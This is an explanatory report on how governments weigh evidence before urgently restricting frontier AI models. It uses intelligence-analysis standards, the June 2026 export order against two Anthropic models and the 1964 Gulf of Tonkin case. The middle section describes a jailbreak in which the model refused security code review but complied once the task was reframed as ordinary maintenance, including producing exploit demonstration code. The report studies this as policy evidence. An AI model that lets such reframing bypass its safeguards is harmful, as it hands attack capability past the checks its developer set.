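# Evidentiary standards for urgent government decisions about frontier AI threats

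## Emergency decisions about AI models and the terms used to judge evidence

An emergency intervention is a government order to halt, restrict or withdraw an AI model, issued within minutes to days and outside the ordinary process. The target is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. An official who is told that such a model is dangerous cannot fully check the report before any harm occurs, and so has to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence while the model keeps running. In June 2026, the US government acted, issuing an order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

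A government may receive several kinds of alarm about AI models. A security researcher may report a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to answer requests it should refuse. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may act outside its test environment, for instance by reaching the open internet from a machine its developers thought they had sealed off. A company may discover that intruders have copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. A laboratory test may show that a model has abilities relevant to weapons, such as correcting a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen.

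The effect of a halt depends on the case. If the company switches off a jailbroken model, the misuse stops at once, but so does people's legitimate work with it. If thieves already have the weights, switching off the company's service does not affect their copy. Capability gain is what a jailbroken or stolen model lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow. A jailbreak that produces instructions anyone could find in a library is still a jailbreak, but its capability gain is close to zero.

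### The legal question and the analytic question

An evidentiary standard is a legal rule about how strong the evidence must be before an official may take a given measure, such as issuing an order. Analytic standards are rules about how analysts make and write an assessment. They help in judging whether the people who assessed the danger did it well.

Suppose a statute lets a minister suspend a model on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it endangers the public. A respected security firm writes that it has jailbroken the model and obtained working attack code, and the minister signs the suspension order within the hour. A court might well accept those grounds, since the firm is expert and its letter is specific. But the analysis behind the order is poor, because nobody on the minister's staff asked whether the code runs or whether an older, free model can write the same code.

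Conversely, a sound assessment can fall short of the legal threshold for action. The staff might spend six hours rerunning the prompt and comparing older models, then report, carefully and with good sources, that a serious danger is about 40 percent likely. If the statute requires the danger to be more likely than not, the minister has no power to act on the report.

### Likelihood, confidence and the two kinds of error

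Likelihood is how probable an event or state of affairs is, expressed as a number or in words tied to a range. Confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support that judgement. A tester who has watched a jailbreak succeed in 140 of 200 attempts can estimate a 70 percent likelihood that it will work next time, with high confidence. An official whose only source is an anonymous post claiming seven successes in ten may reach the same estimate with low confidence. The difference matters in an emergency because new information could change the official's estimate a lot but probably won't change the tester's much.

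A false alarm is action against a threat that was absent or much smaller than believed. For example, a government withdraws a model because it believes the weights were stolen, then learns that a contractor had made an authorised backup. A missed threat is failure to act against a real threat. For example, officials assume that the transfer was a backup when thieves are already running the model. Given the same evidence, an official who demands less proof will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms. Reducing both errors requires better evidence or a better reading of it.

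Mistakenly ordering a model's withdrawal is easier to notice than missing a threat, because customers see within minutes that the model is gone, while a missed threat may take months to surface. A successful order can also look like a false alarm, because the attack it prevented never happens. Orders must therefore be judged by whether the threat was real, and the absence of harm is not enough to determine that.

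Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one explanation than under another. In an invented example, investigators think there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that somebody has stolen a model's weights. They then find a large overnight transfer out of the company's network. If such a transfer would appear after 90 percent of thefts, but also on 60 percent of ordinary nights because of backups, it is only 1.5 times as probable under theft. The odds become 1.5 to 9, which raises the probability of theft only to about 14 percent. If they instead found the model answering questions on a server that the company does not control, and that would happen after half of thefts but in only 0.5 percent of cases without one, the ratio would be 100. The odds would become 100 to 9, and the probability of theft would be about 92 percent.

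### Directive 203

Intelligence agencies have had to write down rules for this kind of judgement. The main American text is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the first version in June 2007 and replaced it in January 2015.

Two intelligence failures led to the directive. The agencies did not piece together the warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, an error that later inquiries examined in detail. The first was a missed threat and the second a false alarm, so simply making analysts more or less cautious would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. In 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of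 National Intelligence and called for finished intelligence to be timely, objective and free of political considerations. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes Directive 203 as the way the agencies carry out the mandate for objectivity and impartiality. The standards also gave the agencies a shared basis for training analysts and grading their work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, traces the methods behind the standards to Cold War figures such as Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, who assumed that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone else.

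The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the directive.

| Standard | What analysts must do | In an alarm about a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe where the information came from and how good it is, including the source's access, motives and expertise | Disclose that the tester works for a rival developer |
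| 2. Uncertainty | Give likelihood and confidence, and explain what causes the doubt | Note that nobody outside the company has seen the logs |
| 3. Information, assumptions and judgements | Keep the three apart, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | Separate "the prompt worked" from "criminals will use it" |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | Consider a badly configured network as well as an agent that broke out |
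| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications | Set out what a halt would and would not stop |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, support it, and acknowledge contrary evidence | Report the failed attempts to reproduce the result |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones, and why | Explain why a model that passed tests in spring now looks dangerous |
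| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement the information allows, hard ones included | Give an estimate even when the evidence is a few hours old |
| 9. Visuals | Use images or charts where they make the analysis clearer | Draw a timeline of the agent's actions |

The second standard includes a fixed table of probability words. In the eighth, which tends to get less attention than it deserves, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who writes only that the danger "cannot be excluded" is safe from blame whatever happens, but gives the official no basis for a decision.

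Directive 203 allows for urgent work by having analysts apply its standards in a way that suits each product's purpose, sources and production timeline. A one-page note can therefore comply without the detail of a forty-page study. But the directive doesn't bind every office that could use it. It applies to the intelligence agencies and to any part of another department that the President designates, or that the Director and the department's head designate together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, is in the Commerce Department, outside the intelligence community. Unless it is designated, CAISI can assess a dangerous model without following the directive.

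### Revision and dispute in 2025 and 2026

ODNI's technical amendments to the directive since 2015 gave its analytic ombuds, who hears complaints of bias, an independent position and required annual training for analysts. There is no sign of a rewrite in 2025 or 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' online list of directives includes 2025 changes to other directives but still dates this one January 2015. The list is weak evidence that the directive wasn't rewritten, since it also omits the technical amendments.

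Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write the standards into law. The committee voted 14 to 3 in May 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate. Most products would need a section explaining their tradecraft, covering sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would not need this section. The standards would still apply to short notes, but a warning written in the first hour of an AI emergency could easily fall under 300 words, and its readers would then get no account of how the analysts reached their view. The bill also omits the directive's sentence about not avoiding difficult judgements, though the Director could restore it through guidance.

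The more prominent dispute is about who enforces the standards. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or substantially revised 19 of its reports because, it said, they broke the tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal CIA review agreed. The agency released three, on women in white extremist movements, LGBT activists in the Middle East and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, noted that they came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. The CIA's announcement does not identify which of the nine standards each report broke, and outsiders cannot read the other 16, so they have little basis for judging whether the review was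 fair.

The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* accepts that reviewing old analysis is routine but objects to making it a public event. It argues that analysts who fear a political backlash will hedge and assess fewer things with confidence. Curlee (2026) similarly argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances teach intelligence staff to keep quiet. Neither piece measures the effect, but the mechanism is plausible and would also apply to AI. An agency that publicly punishes staff for false alarms but never for missed threats should expect them to report fewer threats.

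Others doubt that the standards have much effect in daily practice. The article in The Cipher Brief warns that they could become a performative bureaucratic exercise, and notes that relevance to the decision-maker is only fifth of the nine. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework for probability.

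Officials can also disregard good analysis, because Directive 203 governs only the analysts and not the people who read their work and make the decisions. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Michael Bennet wrote that senior officials had apparently discounted US assessments of how a war with Iran would unfold, in favour of more optimistic Israeli ones.

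### How far intelligence is a fair comparison

An official who receives a warning about an AI model is in much the same position as one who receives a spy's report. The evidence is incomplete, and it is partly secret because the company guards its logs and the government may classify its own tests. It often comes from people with something to gain, such as a competitor, a researcher seeking credit, or the developer, which wants to keep selling the model. The official also has to decide by a deadline. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital systems that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error that would reveal the problem. A good example would be a polished screen recording of a jailbreak that is forwarded to six officials in ten minutes.

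Testing an AI model differs greatly from intelligence analysis because the test can often be repeated. An analyst who wants to know whether a foreign leader plans to attack cannot replay the leader's decision under slightly different conditions, but a tester with access to a model can repeat a prompt, vary it, and try it on last year's models within an hour. This is a large advantage in assessing jailbreaks and weapons-relevant abilities. An official who has the access and time to run these tests but doesn't has much less excuse than an intelligence analyst would.

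A failed retest may mean very little, because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, five attempts in a row will all fail 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Thirty straight failures would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so they would be decent evidence that the reported success rate is wrong. The company may also have patched the model between the report and the retest, in which case the testers are examining a different system from the one that caused the alarm.

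Theft, by contrast, is a past event that investigators have to reconstruct from logs and witnesses. An agent's breakout falls in between, because engineers can rebuild the test environment and run the agent again, but they may not reproduce the exact conditions that let it escape. In all these cases, what people intend to do with a dangerous model is as hard to establish as any other adversary's intentions. Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model will help design a pathogen, but not whether anyone plans to use it for that.

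## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who spoke to reporters while the two sides were still bargaining.

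### Worries about Mythos before the release

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 12 US technology and financial firms so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers found them. The model could discover unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies and later showed the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic afterwards told officials about some 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

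According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this firm. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the firm's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post's sources were anonymous and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. If the Post is right, part of the government wanted controls before it had heard of any jailbreak of Fable.

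Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad because of a separate contract dispute. Anthropic had refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the US. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

### 9 June: the release

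On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got only slightly past them would unlock only those requests.

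The evidence available on release day was favourable, though it came from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, private testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that it had notified the government several times about the release and that the government did not object.

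### 11 June: Amazon's report reaches officials

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. That week Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found they could get it to do security work its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

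There are two accounts of how that happened. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a call scheduled for another topic, and that White House officials referred him to Bessent. In this version, Jassy also stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it keeps those discussions private.

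Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not name them or say what evidence they had. Their calls would be much stronger evidence if each company had run its own test than if they were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's.

At this point very few people had seen the technical evidence. Amazon's researchers had written it up in a paper, Anthropic had reviewed a version, and officials had Amazon's account of the evidence. Anthropic also sent the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She describes the paper in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it.

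By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, Opus, open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic's later description adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Such code can help a defender check a repair or give an attacker a starting point.

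### 12 June: the demand, the letter and the shutdown

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic gave a different account, in which the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

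Herrera and Nolan describe the demand slightly differently again, as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because Anthropic's eventual fix required training a new classifier, which would be hard to do and test in an hour and a half.

During the calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., but the models stayed online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about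 10 p.m. both models were offline.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis for the order, but it was still inferring this on the day it shut down the models.

### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the next day. *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (ANI, 2026) quotes the post at length. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, "Dario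 refused", and Commerce then issued the control "reluctantly". He said the government wanted to lift the control as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

Sacks also argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak that let people operate the weapon. This argument is strong if the jailbreak unlocked what makes Mythos dangerous, but Anthropic denies that it did. Sacks was passing on what others had told him. He begins the post, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), by explaining that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true.

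A senior White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, and officials regarded this as "proof", according to a summary by the news site We Got This Covered. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* similarly reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work and that the agency concluded the guardrails could be stripped away. It is unclear from the official's remark whether the NSA established that the prompts worked as Amazon described, which Anthropic accepts, or that they gave an attacker something new, which would be much more serious.

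*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan, summarizing the same reporting, says the group used Amazon's jailbreak, which is a different and more alarming claim. Gizmodo suggests the suspicion may refer to the South Korean telecommunications firm. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak with the company.

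The administration's last argument was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first called the jailbreak "not a real issue" and declined to do anything. The same reporters were told that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official said the government had singled out one company because no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a small flaw in Fable's safeguards is more worrying than a large one in a weaker model's, because it could give access to more dangerous capabilities.

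A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be roughly right if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model that afternoon but was willing to work on the bypass. Sacks also denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, though his remarks are poor evidence of Lutnick's motives.

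### Anthropic's case

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it the same evening. It said that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to harm. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with transparent rules and decisions based on technical facts.

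Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, so it had strong financial reasons to call the jailbreak minor whether or not it was. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, which makes its warning harder to explain as an attack on a rival.

Moussouris largely agreed with Anthropic. She thought the researchers had made defensive requests and the model had behaved as it should, because defenders need AI to repair a flaw, explain the repair and test it. She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defence. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic was not paying her. However, Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and other experts could not check her description of it.

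The choice of reader also caused political trouble. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her might have helped bring about the order. That complaint is not evidence about whether she read the paper correctly.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos are very good, but "not uniquely good", at finding and exploiting flaws, and that several other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar code reviews. The signatories knew the field, so their letter is decent evidence about what other models could do in June 2026. It is weak evidence about what Amazon had found because, as Moussouris acknowledged, they had not read Amazon's paper.

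### How an is-informed letter works

Commerce normally controls exports by publishing rules, often after inviting public comment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that a particular item now needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but the company has to treat it as one until Commerce grants a licence.

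The letter covered people inside the US because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents, but a company that cannot verify which users are exempt has to block all its users or risk breaking the law.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions that Commerce relied on. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses that covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging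 technology essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to that section. Rep. Liccardo's office published their twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce would probably reply that users can copy much of a model's ability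 through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, that argument fits the rules poorly, because they exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, though he was writing the day before the letter became public and had to guess at its grounds. He found the legal framework plausible on its face. The weights are clearly technology, and some dangerous answers might be too, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But to justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.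 Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The House members' questions also show how little the public knew about the evidentiary standard. They asked for the factual basis for finding an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, the test in the regulation Lutnick had cited. That test specifies how serious the risk must be, but not how strong the evidence for it must be. The members asked which tests and red-team reports supported the finding, who had prepared them, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June.

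### 13 to 30 June: talks, new safeguards and the models' return

Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Anthropic on Saturday 13 June, and by Sunday the company's senior technical staff were in Washington. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and settle how to judge future jailbreaks.

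On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials were most worried about who could use the model, since they could vet a short list of American organisations but not the general public. Neither side announced any new finding about the jailbreak that day.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had run the comparison it had appealed to on the first evening. It reported that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, at least eight in all, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a small and older Anthropic model.

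These results suggest that the capability gain in Amazon's examples was close to zero. They are weaker evidence of what the same technique might have drawn out of Fable on harder code, where Fable could do things that Haiku can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only harmless material at the margin of what its safeguards block. The company ran these tests on its own product, and its post doesn't include the prompts, number of attempts or success rates.

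Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. As a result of the change, Fable refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

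Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". They must have tested the new ones between 12 and 30 June, because the classifier was a response to Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no date for the tests of the old ones. If CAISI had reached its view before 12 June, Commerce already had evidence that pointed against the order. Otherwise, Lutnick could not have known of that view. CAISI's reported view is compatible with the NSA's, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

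*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick recorded in the letter ending the controls. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Separately, the company promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

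The settlement left the dispute over the original danger unresolved. The government got the fix it had asked for, and Anthropic got its models back while still maintaining that the jailbreak had been minor. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

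### July: Kessler's testimony

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Officials from several agencies did discuss Fable on 12 June, and the NSA reportedly checked Amazon's findings, so Kessler was referring to the formal procedure.

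When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's call, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. In S&P Global's account, he did not say that CAISI had tested Fable before the letter went out, or what it had found.

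Kessler's wording could describe an evaluation of this particular jailbreak or a broader evaluation of the risks of releasing a Mythos-class model. An evaluation of the jailbreak could have taken about a day at most, because Amazon's findings reached officials on Thursday and the letter went out late on Friday afternoon. A broader evaluation could have started much earlier, and the NSA's reported push for controls suggests that someone had already been thinking about those risks.

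### What is agreed, disputed and secret

Both sides accept that:

- a tester got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block;
- the government asked Anthropic to act before sending the letter, and the models were still running when it arrived;
- Anthropic later added a classifier against the technique, and Commerce then lifted the controls.

They disagree, or their unnamed sources do, about:

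- whether the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities or only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do;
- whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem or only to withdraw the model at once;
- whether officials spent hours asking for cooperation or opened with a 90-minute ultimatum;
- whether the Pentagon dispute played any part.

The public still lacks:

- the full text of Amazon's report;
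- the NSA's review, including what it tested and how;
- the dates, methods and results of CAISI's tests, beyond Anthropic's one-sentence summary;
- the grounds for suspecting that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos;
- the names of the other companies that called officials, and what they said.

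## Intelligence failures under alarm: Tonkin, Yom Kippur, Al-Shifa and Iraq

Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence behind the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They can check the evidence in some older emergencies, because inquiries and declassified files have established what officials knew and, in most cases, what was true. In August 1964 the United States retaliated for a naval attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened. In October 1973 Israel failed to prepare for the attack that began the Yom Kippur War. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample. In 2002 American and British agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have. Officials made several of the same mistakes in 1964 and 2002, although they had an afternoon to assess the evidence in the first case and months in the second.

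### Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin, which nobody seriously disputes. South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding the coast in a covert programme that the US Defense Department oversaw, and the Maddox was nearby collecting radio and radar signals. President Lyndon Johnson sent the ship back on patrol with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy.

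The alarm of 4 August began with a misread message. The fullest account is NSA historian Robert Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency printed in a classified journal in 2001 and released in 2005. US Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam intercepted part of a message about three North Vietnamese boats and sent out an urgent warning of an operation against the destroyers. But the intercepted text named no target, and the phrase the Marines read as "military operations" can also mean a long journey. The boats were in fact salvaging two vessels damaged on 2 August. A US Navy post in the Philippines read the same message as being about refuelling, but it gave its report a lower priority, so the report came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

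The crews therefore expected an attack. The night was dark and stormy, and each ship had a radar out of order. For about three hours the crews tracked contacts that appeared from several directions and vanished, and they fired more than 370 shells. They reported over 20 torpedoes, but the Turner Joy's sonar detected none. The officers later worked out that the Maddox's sonar operators had been hearing their own ship's propellers during sharp turns. A Navy pilot who searched at low altitude for more than 90 minutes saw no boats.

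Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, sent a message that reached Washington at 1:27 p.m. on 4 August. He wrote that many of the contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful, blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and ended, "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken" (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008). Eighty-one minutes later he wrote that he was certain the original ambush was genuine, although he could not estimate how many boats had taken part. An official who read both messages had some reason to think that something had happened.

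According to Hanyok, Johnson had approved a retaliatory strike by about 2 p.m. and wanted the reported attack verified quickly. Shortly after 4 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp admitted a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike until they had a definite indication of what had happened.

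An NSA translation seemed to settle the matter because it appeared to be a North Vietnamese report of two aircraft shot down and two ships "sacrificed" in the battle. Just before 5 p.m. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed on five grounds for believing in the attack. Sailors had seen a searchlight and a boat's cockpit lights, two intercepted statements described losses and shooting, and Sharp judged the attack real. Both statements came from the same translation, and Sharp told the Joint Staff that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". So up to three of the five grounds depended on one document. The companies' calls to officials about Fable may have had the same weakness.

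The translation was badly wrong. Hanyok found that the NSA had probably joined two separate messages, and that the listening post's "two comrades" had become "two ships" for reasons nobody can now explain. The time on the message shows that its author wrote it at about the moment the destroyers opened fire, too early to report the result of the battle. It probably described the fighting on 2 August. Hanyok calls the decision to link the message to that night an analytic "coin toss". The team that made the decision was small and tired, and some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school.

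There was also strong evidence against an attack. On 2 August American listeners had picked up orders, tracking reports and radio traffic between the boats. On 4 August they heard nothing of the kind, though a real attack would very probably have produced some traffic. Hanyok also calculates that patrol boats from the base the NSA later suggested would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 percent above their top speed, to reach the place where the Maddox first detected them. Anyone with a chart and the boats' specifications could have made that calculation the same afternoon.

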